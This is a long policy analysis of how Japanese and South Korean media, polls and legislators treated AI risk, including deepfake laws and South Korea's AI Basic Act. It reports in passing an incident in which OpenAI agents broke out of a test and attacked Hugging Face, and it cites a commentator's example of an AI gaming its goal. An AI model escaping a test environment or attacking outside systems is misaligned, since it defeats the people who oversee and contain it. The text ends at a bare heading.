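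Japanese coverage of fake news shows how a danger can remain foreign news for years. In *News on Fake News*, Cheng (2023) studied 1,624 articles on the subject in Japan's four largest national newspapers from 2016 to 2021. One of the two main framings presented fake news as mostly an American political issue centred on President Trump. By 2026, surveys and that year's election showed that false information had become a domestic worry. Loss of control of AI could also come to be seen as a domestic problem, but fake news spread easily to Japanese social media, where voters could see it for themselves.

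| Study | Material | Method | Industry | Jobs and misinformation | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | 11,116 Korean headlines, 2016–2021 | Topic model | Most of the seven topics | Not among the Korean topics | Not among the topics |
| Choi and Cho | 338 Korean articles, 2022–2023 | Coding by hand | 53.0% | No separate categories | No category |
| Chang, as described by Dolan | 584 articles from two Korean newspapers, 2022–2023 | Coding by hand | Stressed by the Chosun Ilbo | Stressed by the Hankyoreh | Not among the themes described |
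| Kim and Jung | 56,468 Korean articles, 2023–2024 | Topic model and similarity scores | All six of the largest topics | Scores, not shares | No separate item |
| Chen and Hodošček | Japanese specialist and newspaper sentences | Similarity of sentences | Among the shared subjects | Not separated | Not separated |
| Maruyama | Japanese editorials on the 2025 plan | Word frequency | Prominent | Malicious use prominent | Not separated |
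| Cheng | 1,624 Japanese articles on fake news, 2016–2021 | Network of words | Outside the subject | All on misinformation | Outside the subject |

Studies from elsewhere show that journalists can cover AI risk heavily without saying much about catastrophe. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) found societal risks in 50.6% of articles in a worldwide sample and legal or rights-related risks in 32.9%, but these categories are very broad. To test the claim about weak demand, a study of Japan and South Korea would need separate codes for extinction and loss of control, and another for whether the story is domestic or foreign.

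### Events that should have raised coverage

In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in Seoul. Choi and Cho describe the match as the moment AI caught South Korea's attention, and they take the popular phrase "AlphaGo shock" as a sign of the fear it caused. "Go" was the most frequent word in the Korean headlines that Park and colleagues studied, appearing 620 times, ahead of "Samsung" with 545. But some of this was sports news, since the words most typical of the AlphaGo topic included the name of a Go tournament and the term for match commentary.

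Coverage kept growing after the match. Park and colleagues found an average of 77 Korean AI headlines a month in the last ten months of 2016, 211 a month in 2018 and 280 a month in 2020. They also cite Choi Hyun-jong, who found a similar yearly rise in AI articles between 2015 and 2020, on a wider range of subjects, and Noh Seol-hyun, who sorted 3,889 articles from 2016 to 2019 into ten topics.

The number of newspaper articles in Japan peaked in 2018 and then gradually declined, according to *AI・ロボット・サイボーグに対する社会的眼差しの変化と夢*, a 2021 book chapter published by Keiso Shobo. The Japanese and South Korean counts come from different newspapers and searches, so only their direction is worth comparing. They suggest that interest in AI was growing in South Korea while fading in Japan, before ChatGPT revived it in both countries.

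ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and on 29 March 2023 Elon Musk, AI researchers and others called for a pause in developing the most powerful systems. Choi and Cho compared 126 articles from the four months before the call with 212 from the three months after it, so the daily rate roughly doubled. The share on law and policy rose from 14.3% to 19.8%, and the share on human interest or conflict rose from 7.1% to 15.1%. Choi and Cho attribute the growing interest in law to the public warnings.

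This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than they suggest. They report the change in subject as significant at the 1% level. However, their test result (χ² = 8.277 with four degrees of freedom) means that a change at least this large would appear by chance about 8% of the time, above even the usual 5% threshold. The change in headlines passes that threshold, at about 3%, but the share about human interest or conflict rose from 14.3% to 24.1%, more than the share about law. The tone of the articles didn't change significantly. The new interest may also have come from ChatGPT's spread or from that May's extinction statement, which falls in the same period.

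Elsewhere, coverage may have become more anxious. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found that the share of articles containing language about danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8% after ChatGPT's release. These figures aren't comparable with the 7.4% of Korean articles that were negative, because Choi and Cho judged the tone of the whole article, while a single passage containing a word such as "risk", "harm" or "safe" could count as language about danger.

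The Seoul summit of May 2024 falls near the end of Kim and Jung's collection. They noticed bursts of coverage around major events, but the six largest topics of the whole period were commercial. Newspapers may still have covered the summit. Even heavy coverage over two or three weeks would be a small part of 18 months of articles, and many reports on AI safety might not have used the phrase "generative AI".

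The deepfake scandal broke later that summer, when South Koreans learned that people were sharing fake sexual images of students and other women in online chat groups. Kim and Jung's collection had ended on 30 June, and *Discourse Analysis on Deepfake Technology Using Text Mining* (Choi, Jung and Kim, 2022) came out two years before the scandal, so neither study can show whether it received more coverage than the summit. Comparing coverage of the two events in BIGKinds, with the same newspapers and the same number of weeks, would be an easy and useful test of whether journalists give more space to harms with identifiable victims.

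### How reporters told the story in 2026

In March 2026, before that summer's incidents, Kim Jae-hyung of the Dong-A Ilbo, a South Korean daily, wrote that the fear of robots ruling humanity still seemed remote to AI users. He cited a project in which the American company Anthropic had its AI interview 80,508 people in 159 countries. They worried most about unreliable answers, followed by unemployment and losing the ability to think for themselves. Kim's message to the industry was that people want AI that makes life easier, not just faster and cleverer AI. He relied on an AI company's study of AI users, who may well be less afraid of AI than other people.

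Four months later, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. *Has AI become too powerful to control?*, a wire story from New York, ran on Japan Today, an English-language site in Tokyo. The reporter treats the attack partly as a cybersecurity failure, but he also asks whether people can control these systems at all. An expert from Georgetown University compares AI testing to research on dangerous viruses. The politics in the story are American, with a fight in Washington over vetting new models and a bill in Congress to require a kill switch.

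In October, Yoichi Onishi, a technology specialist at the Japanese broadcaster TBS, gave a fuller account of loss of control. News On Japan's *Rapid AI Advances Raise Questions Over Safety* describes how he explained AI that improves itself, which could leave people with less and less say. To show how a system can follow an instruction in a way nobody wanted, he said an AI told to finish first in a marathon might take a taxi. The example makes the danger easy to understand without science fiction, and Onishi treats the danger as a problem with how AI pursues goals, not just as a computer break-in.

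South Korean journalists covered American fears about AI as a story about American politics. SBS News broke down a poll on extinction by whether respondents had voted for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. It described AI laboratory chiefs' calls to slow down with an existing Korean label, roughly "the case for adjusting the speed". Segye Ilbo linked another poll to the coming midterm elections and noted that the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon both wanted regulation. Neither report covered what South Koreans thought or what their own government should do.

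At the World Knowledge Forum in Seoul in September, the American computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy said that people were not truly in control of AI agents. He argued that companies should have to prove to government agencies that their systems are safe, and that nobody should build superintelligence until people know how to control it. He made these arguments at a prominent event in South Korea, but this account comes from Viet Nam News (2026) and does not show how South Korean journalists reported them.

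These articles are examples of how journalists told the story, but there are too few to show how common each approach was. Most presented the danger as foreign news or as a technical problem, and none was mainly about what the Japanese or South Korean government should do. That may be because the attack began at an American company and the best-known calls for a slowdown came from Americans. Editorials would be a better place to look for demands on the two governments, since editorial writers often address their own politicians. Maruyama's study suggests that Japanese editorial writers do debate AI risk when they have a domestic plan to discuss.

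### Whether coverage changes opinion

News coverage, even when heavy, does little to turn public worry into law if it doesn't affect readers. The best experimental evidence on whether it does comes from Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich. They ran three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain to test whether warnings about catastrophe distract people from harms that AI already causes. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, some read about present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, and others read about benefits.

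The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* reports that the warnings raised fear of catastrophe but did not reduce concern about present harms, which worried people more throughout. Newspaper coverage of extinction therefore doesn't seem to make readers care less about biased decisions or lost jobs.

There is some reason to expect a similar result in Japan and South Korea. Respondents to the Japanese communications ministry's survey worried about several AI dangers at once, and reactions to frightening headlines don't seem specific to English speakers.

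The size of the effect might be quite different, however. The participants read what the researchers gave them, while someone scrolling through Naver can skip a story about extinction. British and American readers may also find warnings from English-speaking experts more relevant than Korean or Japanese readers do. The fear may fade within days unless new stories renew it.

A more serious limitation is that the experiments measured concern, not salience. Hoes and Gilardi also asked whether attention to extinction crowds out other AI issues. The reverse question is more relevant in Japan and South Korea, where constant news about chips and deepfakes may leave little room for coverage of extinction.

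Kim and Jung collected 68,393 comments on South Korean news articles, taking the ten with the most likes minus dislikes from each article. The largest topic, at 8.1% of the comments they analysed, was short selling, a way of profiting when shares fall. One reader compared ChatGPT to the film *The Terminator* and predicted that machines would make people their servants. The risks that readers discussed only partly matched those in the news. Cybersecurity ranked first in the news but was not among the top five risks in the comments, where jobs ranked fourth.

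Kim and Jung conclude that the news had a limited effect on which risks people discussed. But few readers write comments, and those who do may be unusually interested in shares or unusually angry. Other evidence also suggests that people can worry without much prompting from the press. Park and colleagues thought press coverage might help explain why 45% of South Koreans worried about the safety of AI in a 2021 government survey, but they found that the coverage was mostly promotional. Such coverage could hardly have caused the worry, although it may have kept it from growing.

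### Friendly robots and state-led development

Journalists might play down AI danger for cultural reasons. The best-known explanation for Japan is that people there think of robots as friends. Osamu Tezuka's comic-book hero Astro Boy, a kind-hearted robot child, first appeared in the early 1950s. Ichikawa also credits religion. On this view, stories about machines turning against their makers seem foreign to Japanese editors and readers.

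The anthropologist Jennifer Robertson disputes this view. She argues that Japanese governments and companies actively promote the image of the friendly robot, partly as an answer to an ageing population, so it is not simply inherited from religion. South Korean headlines also linked robots with the home, which is another difficulty for this view because the country does not have Shinto. Household robots may appear in the news in both countries simply because local companies make them.

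The other common explanation applies to both countries. Their governments built up industries after the Second World War by setting national goals and steering money towards chosen companies, and journalists may have learned to treat new technology as a test of national progress. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim similarly argued that South Korean leaders presented nuclear power as a means of national development, while American leaders emphasised containing its dangers. The AI studies fit this pattern quite well. In Park and colleagues' Korean headlines, the word "government" connected the topics of digital platforms and training skilled people, and national strategy was prominent in the Japanese editorials.

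Still, a history of state-led development doesn't make people accept every risk. In 2003 and 2004, residents of Buan in South Korea protested against a planned nuclear waste site until the government dropped the plan. A shared national history also can't explain why the Hankyoreh wrote about a crisis while the Chosun Ilbo wrote about growth. Editors may treat AI as business news partly because many ordinary people own shares in South Korea's large chip and internet companies.

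## What people want from government, and whether it decides votes

Most people in Japan and South Korea tell pollsters they want AI tested and regulated. Politicians can safely ignore this unless some people care enough to change their vote or join a campaign. Pollsters have measured support for testing and regulation much better than people's willingness to act on it.

### Testing and safety institutes

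In Deltapoll's survey of October 2023, 59% of people in Japan agreed that independent experts should test powerful AI to make sure it is safe, and 51% supported a government-backed institute to do this. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation reports that both shares were the lowest of the nine countries surveyed. Support for expert testing was highest in Britain and Singapore, at 76%, and support for an institute was highest in Italy, at 65%.

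The Centre's summary gives the South Korean results only as part of these ranges. Between 59% and 76% of South Koreans must have wanted expert testing and between 51% and 65% supported an institute, so both ideas had majority support. The Japanese majority for an institute is less certain because the margin of error is about three points, and the true share could have been slightly under half.

Low agreement in Japan may not mean opposition. The summary doesn't separate people who disagreed from those who had no view, but other surveys suggest that many Japanese respondents were undecided. When Pew asked in 2025 whether people trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, 37% in Japan were not sure, the highest share in 25 countries. KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), the full account of the 47-country study by Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne,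 reports that 69% of Japanese respondents would be more willing to trust an AI system if it had safeguards such as monitoring and independent checks. That was the lowest share of any country, compared with 89% in Nigeria and Turkey. The Japanese seem less ready to agree with any proposal about AI safety, but most still do.

Japan's government opened its safety institute four months after the Deltapoll survey, with the support of a bare majority at best. It evidently didn't need strong public demand for a step that cost little and placed no duties on companies.

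### Innovation or regulation

Respondents seemed wary of regulation in a survey of 765 people by South Korea's science ministry in June and July 2024. In the survey, 55.2% said innovation was more important than regulation for the safe development of AI, while 34.6% stressed the importance of AI laws and ethical standards (Nam, 2024, *Nearly 60% of Koreans see AI's benefits outweighing risks*). A politician who wanted to regulate lightly could cite this result as public approval.

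The question can't support that conclusion, because people may want both innovation and regulation. Someone who hopes South Korean companies will build better models may also want experts to test them. If forced to choose, she might well pick innovation, because it sounds like a goal while regulation sounds like a restriction. Her answer would then look the same as that of someone who opposed all rules. If the ministry and Deltapoll had surveyed the same people, at least 14% of them, and possibly many more, would have put innovation first and also wanted independent testing (55.2 + 59 − 100 = 14.2).

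An experiment in seven other countries shows that a forced choice can hide much of what people think. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) showed 14,239 people pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, in policing and in war. The proposals varied in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. Respondents picked one proposal from each pair and rated both on a scale from 1 to 7. Varying the features let the researchers estimate how much each one affected people's choices.

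Respondents chose safety-first proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation-first ones, about four times the effect of either of the other features. Yet the average rating of innovation-first proposals was above the midpoint of the scale. Respondents found both kinds acceptable, so a poll that reported only their choices would have made them look more divided than they were.

The experiment ran in December 2025 in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. The preference for safety was weakest in India and China, and in China it was too small to rule out chance. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people there may care more about technology-driven economic growth. South Koreans share some of that enthusiasm, so their preference for safety might also be weak, and the ministry's result may be partly accurate for them. Repeating the experiment in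 Seoul and Tokyo would test this far better than another forced-choice question.

A different question in South Korea produced almost the opposite result. For a study of why people take up generative AI, the research institute KISDI asked 2,000 people to choose up to three policies that would promote its use. Digital Today, a South Korean technology news site, reports that 50.6% chose stronger data protection and ethical rules, and 19.8% put them first. Only 0.1% wanted support for companies' research and development.

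This question favoured rules roughly as strongly as the ministry's favoured innovation. Respondents were thinking about what would make ordinary people comfortable with AI, and a grant to a chip company would do little for that, so the 0.1% doesn't show that the public opposes spending on research. In a survey of 8,000 residents of Gyeonggi, the province around Seoul, 90.3% said that policies on science, technology and AI were important for national competitiveness, according to The Asia Business Daily's *90.3% of Gyeonggi-do Residents Emphasize Importance of Science, Technology, and AI*. But a public agency that promotes science and the economy sponsored the survey, and hardly anyone would call such policies unimportant. Many South Koreans probably want both strong companies and strong protection, and which they appear to prefer depends on the question's wording.

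### Whether existing rules are enough

University of Melbourne researchers asked people whether their country's laws and safeguards were adequate to make AI safe to use. Averaged across four statements, including "There is adequate regulation of AI", 23% of people in Japan agreed and 50% disagreed. South Koreans were almost evenly split, with 37% agreeing and 38% disagreeing. Only Finland and New Zealand had agreement as low as Japan's.

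These answers also suggest that the Japanese are not content with light regulation. Fewer people in Japan thought their country's AI rules were adequate than in Germany (33%) or France (32%), where the EU's AI Act already applied in principle. KPMG found no overall difference on this question between countries covered by the act and other advanced economies, probably because the survey ended before the act's first obligations took effect in February 2025.

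In every country except India, most people also said that AI regulation was needed. The shares ranged from 57% in the United Arab Emirates to 86% in Finland, so the figures for Japan and South Korea must be within that range. At least 60% of people in every country wanted international laws, so most people in Japan and South Korea support international rules of some kind. However, the researchers didn't ask about catastrophic risk or the commitments made at Bletchley and Seoul.

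Japanese support for regulation goes back at least to the spring of 2023, when a poll by the news agency Kyodo, still cited by the Sasakawa Peace Foundation in 2026, found that nearly 70% wanted rules on the development of AI. Worry may be one reason. In KPMG's survey, 70% of people in Japan felt at least moderately worried about AI, more than twice the 31% who told Ipsos in 2026 that AI products made them nervous. KPMG's figure includes moderate worry, and its respondents each answered about one of several kinds of AI, such as AI in healthcare. Even so, it makes the very low Ipsos figures weaker evidence that the public is calm.

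South Koreans have similar doubts about how well prepared their country is. In June 2025 the polling company Hankook Research (한국리서치) surveyed 1,000 adults online and summarised the result as insufficient preparation for AI's potential risks. Only 2.8% of the 35,245 people it invited took part, so people interested in AI may be over-represented.

Support for rules is strongest on problems people encounter themselves. In September 2026 the research firm Opensurvey asked 900 South Korean users of YouTube, Instagram and TikTok about content made with AI. The Korea Times' *8 in 10 Korean social media users want AI content labels* reports that 85.6% wanted the platforms to label it, and 54.1% called labels "absolutely necessary". About half gave as a reason that such content felt artificial or awkward, 39% that they doubted whether it was true, and 33.8% that they felt deceived when nobody disclosed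 the use of AI. Beyond a simple label, 37.8% wanted to know which parts of a post came from AI.

South Korea had legally required AI output to be labelled since January, but the law may not have affected much of what these users saw, or they may not have heard of it. *20대 73% “구분할 수 있다” 믿었지만··· AI 이미지·영상 판별, 세대 불문 ‘혼란’* (2026), an earlier Hankook Research survey, found that 73% of people in their twenties believed they could tell AI images and videos from real ones, but respondents of every generation struggled to do so, which is a reason these users might want help.

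In Japan, the newest comparable result concerns cyberattacks. *76 Pct of Japanese Back Greater Govt Role in Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that in Jiji Press's nationwide interviews in November 2026, 76.9% wanted the central government to be more involved in companies' efforts to prevent leaks of personal data, and 9.5% were opposed. Jiji links the recent surge in leaks to AI, but the question was about protecting data, not restraining AI. The result does show that the Japanese public can be decisive when the harm is familiar, since only 13.6% had no clear opinion.

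### Whom people trust to make the rules

People who want regulation don't necessarily trust their government to provide it. In Pew's 2025 survey, 55% of South Koreans trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively and 29% did not. In Japan, 41% did, 39% did not, and 21% were unsure. The South Korean result matches the 25-country median. It is a little surprising because the interviews took place between January and April 2025 (Poushter et al.), when South Korea was removing President Yoon Suk Yeol from office. Respondents may have been thinking of the country's institutions more than its leaders.

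People who were mainly concerned about AI were the least likely to trust their country to regulate it well. In South Korea, 40% of them did, compared with 66% of those who were mainly excited. In Japan, the shares were 32% and 52%.

| Question | Japan | South Korea | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should independent experts test powerful AI? (2023) | 59% yes | 59–76% yes | Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation |
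| Would you support a government-backed safety institute? (2023) | 51% yes | 51–65% yes | Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation |
| Are current rules and safeguards adequate? (2024–25) | 23% yes, 50% no | 37% yes, 38% no | KPMG |
| Do you trust your own country to regulate AI effectively? (2025) | 41% yes, 39% no | 55% yes, 29% no | Poushter and colleagues |

People who distrust the government might campaign for stricter laws because they don't expect officials to act unprompted, or they might give up. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation argues that low trust in government and business makes the Japanese more pessimistic about AI because those institutions promote it. At least half of the Japanese respondents in the KPMG study lacked confidence in their government to develop and use AI in the public interest. But Lundgren and Tallberg found that trust in government made no clear difference to whether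 people supported AI regulation, so distrust may better explain why people don't press for rules than whether they want them.

### AI in election campaigns

AI featured prominently in South Korea's presidential election of June 2025, but mostly as an industry to build. Lee Jae-myung, who won, promised to invest 100 trillion won and make the country one of the world's top three AI powers. His conservative rival, Kim Moon-soo, promised a fund of the same size and training for 200,000 young specialists. Neither was an obvious choice for voters who wanted tighter control of frontier AI. The election followed President Yoon Suk Yeol's attempt to impose martial law, which mattered far more to most voters than technology policy.

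Lee governed much as he had campaigned. According to the Japan Science and Technology Agency, his government changed science policy to focus on AI, basic research and training skilled people. In a presentation on government support for AI, Kim Don-jeong of Korea University lists five AI items among the government's 123 national tasks of September 2025: computing infrastructure, wider use of AI, leading technology and skilled people, AI in public administration, and an "AI basic society" intended to protect people's safety and quality of life. The last item includes a foundation for ethics, safety and trust, so the government does address safety, but as one part of a plan for growth.

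South Korea's local elections in June 2026 were a poor test of whether voters want rules on frontier AI. Governors and mayors can attract data centres or buy AI services for their offices, but they can't decide which models a company may release. The vote also came a month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so the results can't reflect any change in voters' priorities after the attack.

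Japan elected a new lower house in October 2024, half of its upper house in July 2025, and another lower house in February 2026. A political funding scandal dominated the first campaign, and the cost of living was the leading issue in the other two. The Liberal Democratic Party said it wanted to make Japan the world's most "AI-friendly" country. The party most closely associated with AI was Team Mirai, which the AI engineer Takahiro Anno founded in 2025. It won an upper house seat in 2025 and several lower house seats in 2026 by promising to use digital technology to improve politics and public services. Its success shows that a party can win votes in Japan by talking about AI, though its voters were supporting more use of AI rather than limits on it.

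AI also affected the 2026 campaign through the fake news programmes on YouTube, which made false information an election issue in a way that loss of control was not. A candidate in either country may well have mentioned human extinction in a speech or questionnaire, and a search of manifestos and debate transcripts would settle that. But a passing mention would not make it an issue that decided votes.

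Polls on the most important election issues are a limited guide to concern about AI. Japanese pollsters usually ask voters to pick from a list of subjects such as prices, pensions, childcare, defence and political funding. If AI isn't on the list, its absence from the results doesn't show that voters are unconcerned, and someone worried about AI's effect on her job would probably pick the economy. The Public First survey of 15 countries shows that AI can rank much higher when people are asked about issues beyond the next election.

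### Who presses for action

Organised groups can influence politicians even when most voters are focused on other issues. In both countries, the groups with the clearest demands on AI represent people who expect to lose something specific.

In Japan, these are mostly creators and publishers. Voice actors want companies to stop copying their voices without permission, artists object to copyright rules that let developers train AI on their work, and news organisations have called for a change in the law because they believe AI search engines infringe their copyright. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation cites these complaints among the reasons for Japanese unease about AI. Voice actors are few, but millions of people know their work, and news organisations can publicise their own cause.

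South Korean unions have more bargaining power. In January 2026 the union at Hyundai Motor said it would not accept humanoid robots in the company's factories without an agreement with workers. The coalition AI Civil Action focuses mainly on human rights, but its demands could overlap with those of people worried about catastrophe, since both want companies to assess risks and be held accountable for harm.

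Groups that work mainly on catastrophic risk have far fewer members than a large union. In Japan, the AI Alignment Network and AI Safety Tokyo bring together researchers and other interested people, and mainly promote study and discussion. PauseAI goes further and demands a halt to frontier AI development. A legislator who ignored all of these groups would probably see no effect at the next election.

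A dispute over school textbooks in South Korea shows how public pressure can change AI policy. The education ministry planned to introduce textbooks with built-in AI in 2025. Parents petitioned the National Assembly, teachers' unions objected, and in August 2025 legislators stripped the books of their official textbook status. The opponents had a specific demand and a deadline, and the change would have affected their own children. People who fear losing control of AI have no equivalent domestic decision to block, because companies in California make most of the important decisions.

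South Korean legislators have kept proposing AI bills since the AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Digital Today counted nine in the first part of the year and judged that only two directly protected users. Chung Chun-saeng of the Rebuilding Korea Party wanted AI services to warn users that AI output on medicine, law or finance can't replace an expert's judgement, and to add protections for children. Lee Sang-hwi of the conservative People Power Party proposed fines of up to 30 million won for removing or altering AI labels. Three of the other bills would support data centres, and the rest concerned training data, education in AI skills and changes in employment.

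None of the nine bills, as described, deals with loss of control. But Digital Today appears to have counted them before the summer's incidents, so a later bill could address it. It is still unclear whether any party or legislator in South Korea or Japan has taken up the subject since July 2026. If some have, it would be most useful to know whether they were responding to constituents or to what they had read about OpenAI and Anthropic.

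### How much the preference matters to people

Different pollsters, using online panels and personal interviews, found that majorities in both countries want more safeguards. Few respondents were actively opposed in the polls that reported opposition. The main exception is the ministry's forced-choice question, but its result doesn't show that South Koreans reject rules.

The evidence that it is also shallow is good but less direct. In KPMG's survey, fewer than 17% of people in advanced economies such as Japan and South Korea said they knew of any law or government policy on AI in their country, and voters can't reward or punish a politician for a law they have never heard of. Those with an opinion of the government's performance tend to hold it mildly. In KISDI's survey, 50.5% of South Koreans rated the government's response on AI as average, 26.4% as poor and 23.2% as good. Only 19.3% thought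 policymakers took enough account of citizens' opinions, 32% thought they did not, and almost half took neither view. In Pew's survey, just 4% of South Koreans and 7% of Japanese had no trust at all in their own country to regulate AI.

These questions, like the extinction statement, did not test whether people would give anything up for safer AI. They also did not test whether a candidate's position on AI would change anyone's vote. Researchers could find out by adapting Lundgren and Tallberg's method. They would show voters pairs of invented candidates who differ on taxes, pensions, defence and the testing of frontier AI, then measure how many percentage points of support a candidate's position on testing adds or removes.

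A government can also go against a strong public preference. In August 2023, a poll by the Mainichi Shimbun, a Japanese national newspaper, found that 66% of respondents wanted the government to scrap or postpone its plan to merge health insurance cards with the national identity card. The plan affected almost everyone, and people understood it well enough to object. The government still stopped issuing the old cards in December 2024.

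## Why deepfake laws passed quickly and frontier-risk rules did not

South Korea's parliament has toughened the law on deepfakes twice since late 2023, the second time within weeks of a scandal. It has also passed a general AI law with duties for companies that build frontier AI, but the science ministry has postponed the fines. Japan's first AI law has no penalties. These events support the claim about weak demand less than they first seem to. Politicians seem to have acted where the public insisted, but the two deepfake laws had different causes, and in 2026 Japan's government began drafting penalties for frontier AI companies without any obvious campaign by voters.

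### The ban on deepfakes in election campaigns

Deepfakes entered South Korean politics as a campaign tool. In the 2022 presidential election, the People Power Party made videos, popular with voters in their twenties and thirties, in which an AI avatar of its candidate, Yoon Suk Yeol, answered questions from the public. Before the local elections that June, some of the party's candidates used an avatar of Yoon, by then president, to make it look as if he endorsed them. The election commission could do little because the law had no penalty for such videos, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Deepfakes, real votes* (2026).

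A South Korean parliamentary committee took up deepfakes in election campaigns in November 2023. Its members first leaned towards allowing AI-made campaign material if it was labelled, and discussed how AI could make campaigns cheaper. Jang Dong-hyeok of the People Power Party then argued that fake videos were hard to define in law and easy to abuse, and the committee moved towards a complete ban in the last 90 days before an election. A subcommittee approved the ban unanimously, according to The Asia Business Daily's *'Deepfake Election Campaign' Ban Law Passes Subcommittee of Political Reform Special Committee*, and the National Assembly passed it on 20 December.

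During those 90 days, nobody may make or share AI-generated sounds, images or videos for campaigning if they are hard to tell from real ones. The penalty is up to seven years in prison or a fine of 10 million to 50 million won. Before that period, campaigners may use such material if they label it, and can be fined up to 10 million won if they don't, according to The Asia Business Daily's *From Next Year's General Election, 'Ban on Deepfake Election Campaigns'*. The ban took effect in late January 2024 (Verfassungsblog, 2024), in time for April's general election.

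Legislators passed the law in less than two months, but public demand may not have been the reason. The committee's chair, Nam In-soon, said that deepfakes could distort voters' judgement, according to The Asia Business Daily. Legislators had as much reason to fear this as voters did, because many were about to stand for re-election and a convincing fake could have made them lose their seats.

Enforcement was much slower. MLex's *First enforcement of election law on AI deepfakes reported in South Korea* (2025) dates the first reported case to December 2025, when two people were fined 5 million won each. By 20 May 2026 the commission had requested the deletion of 8,832 posts about the coming local elections, but the authorities had filed only two criminal complaints.

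### The sexual deepfake scandal of 2024

The law on sexual deepfakes is better evidence of public pressure. In the first eight months of 2024, 781 victims, including 288 minors, asked a national support centre for help, according to The Star's *When adults too need protection* (2024). Activists protested after the scandal over online chat groups broke that August, and police had handled more than 800 cases by late September (China Daily, 2024).

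Making sexual deepfakes to distribute them was already punishable by up to five years in prison. On 25 September the Assembly's legislation and judiciary committee approved a bill that also punished people who possessed or watched them. The Korea Times' *Parliamentary committee passes bill imposing imprisonment* (2024) reported that the committee acted "amid public alarm". The full Assembly passed the bill the next day by 241 votes to none, with eight abstentions. Anyone who buys, stores or watches such material now faces up to three years in prison or a fine of up to 30 million won. The maximum sentence for making it rose to seven years, and prosecutors no longer have to prove that the maker meant to distribute it.

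Legislators disagreed about whether to punish only people who knew they were watching a deepfake. An opposition amendment deleted the word "knowingly" just before the vote, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Possession or Viewing of Deepfake Sexual Exploitation Material Punishable by Imprisonment*. Daum's *Assembly passes bills to toughen punishment for deepfake sex crimes* reports instead that the two main parties agreed to protect people who had viewed the material unknowingly. On either account, legislators settled this difficult question in about a day, without delaying the bill.

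The bill had advantages besides public support. Legislators only had to widen an existing offence, and the new penalties fell on individuals rather than on the companies whose services they used, so no industry had a reason to lobby against it. A law requiring messaging companies to search for deepfakes at their own expense would have been a fairer comparison with rules on frontier AI, and it might well have taken longer to pass.

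### What South Korea requires of frontier developers

Three months later, on 26 December 2024, the same Assembly passed the AI Basic Act (Foley, *South Korea National Assembly passes new AI bill*). It took effect on 22 January 2026, and its safety duties for the most powerful models depend on how much computation was used to train them. The science ministry set the threshold at a total of 10²⁶ floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026).

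A company whose model passes the threshold has to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life and prepare for incidents. Baker Botts, a law firm, describes a draft notice that adds criteria based on risk and would require companies to report to the government every year. They would also have to report within three months of confirmation that the rules applied to them, within a month of a major change or new risk, and within seven days of a serious incident. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* points out that a model can also fall under separate rules for "high-impact" AI. Those rules cover ten fields, including health care, nuclear power and hiring.

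These duties put part of what ministers discussed at Seoul into law, but the penalties are small. The ministry first orders a company to correct the problem and can fine it up to 30 million won if it does not comply, according to Digital Watch's *South Korea sets the global standard for frontier AI regulation*. The maximum fine for watching a sexual deepfake is the same, and that offence can also lead to prison.

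In November 2025 the Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* announced a grace period of at least a year for these fines. During that time the ministry will generally not investigate companies except in cases of serious harm such as loss of life, according to the US International Trade Administration. Officials may extend the period, Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* reports. Outside those cases, companies can't be fined until January 2027 at the earliest, more than two years after the Assembly passed the law.

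| | Election deepfakes | Sexual deepfakes | Frontier AI duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 20 December 2023 | 26 September 2024 | 26 December 2024 |
| Immediate pressure | General election in April 2024 | Scandal and protests | No comparable event |
| Who bears the cost | Campaigners | People who make or watch them | AI companies |
| Maximum penalty | Seven years in prison or 50 million won | Seven years in prison for making them, three years or 30 million won for watching | 30 million won, after a company ignores an order |

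When South Korea's AI Act took effect, a South Korean official said that its aim "is not to stop AI development through regulation", according to CoinGeek's *South Korea AI Act comes into force with safety measures*. The official called the law a foundation for further discussion.

Kim Hyun, a Democratic Party member of the Assembly's science committee, was dismissive when an interviewer raised human extinction in autumn 2026. In OhmyNews' *AI로 인류 멸종? 한국은 다른 것부터 고민해야 한다* (2026), Kim sympathised with American developers who wanted time to build safeguards, but said the debate did not apply to South Korea, which was still building its own models. Kim thought companies should solve the problem of AI getting out of control, and the education system should teach people to recognise deepfakes and scams.

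Kim's fellow legislators have similar priorities. OhmyNews' *쏟아지는 AI 입법에... 정부, 일관된 '입법 틀' 마련* (2026) reports that legislators proposed 477 bills mentioning AI between the start of the current Assembly in 2024 and 19 October 2026. Officials classified 102 of them under preventing misuse and 15 under safety and trust. The categories are broad, so probably only a few of the 15 concern catastrophic risk.

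At least two recent bills come close to addressing catastrophic AI risk. In June 2026, Kim Hyun and eleven colleagues proposed requiring companies to set limits in advance on what their AI agents may do. On 3 August, after the attack on Hugging Face, Kim Sung-won of the People Power Party and nine others proposed that the state designate and manage models that might seriously endanger national security or public safety. *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026) describes the second bill mainly as a defence against cyberattacks. So some legislators have taken up dangerous models, but they present them as a security problem and don't mention extinction.

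### Why public anxiety led to a mild law in Japan

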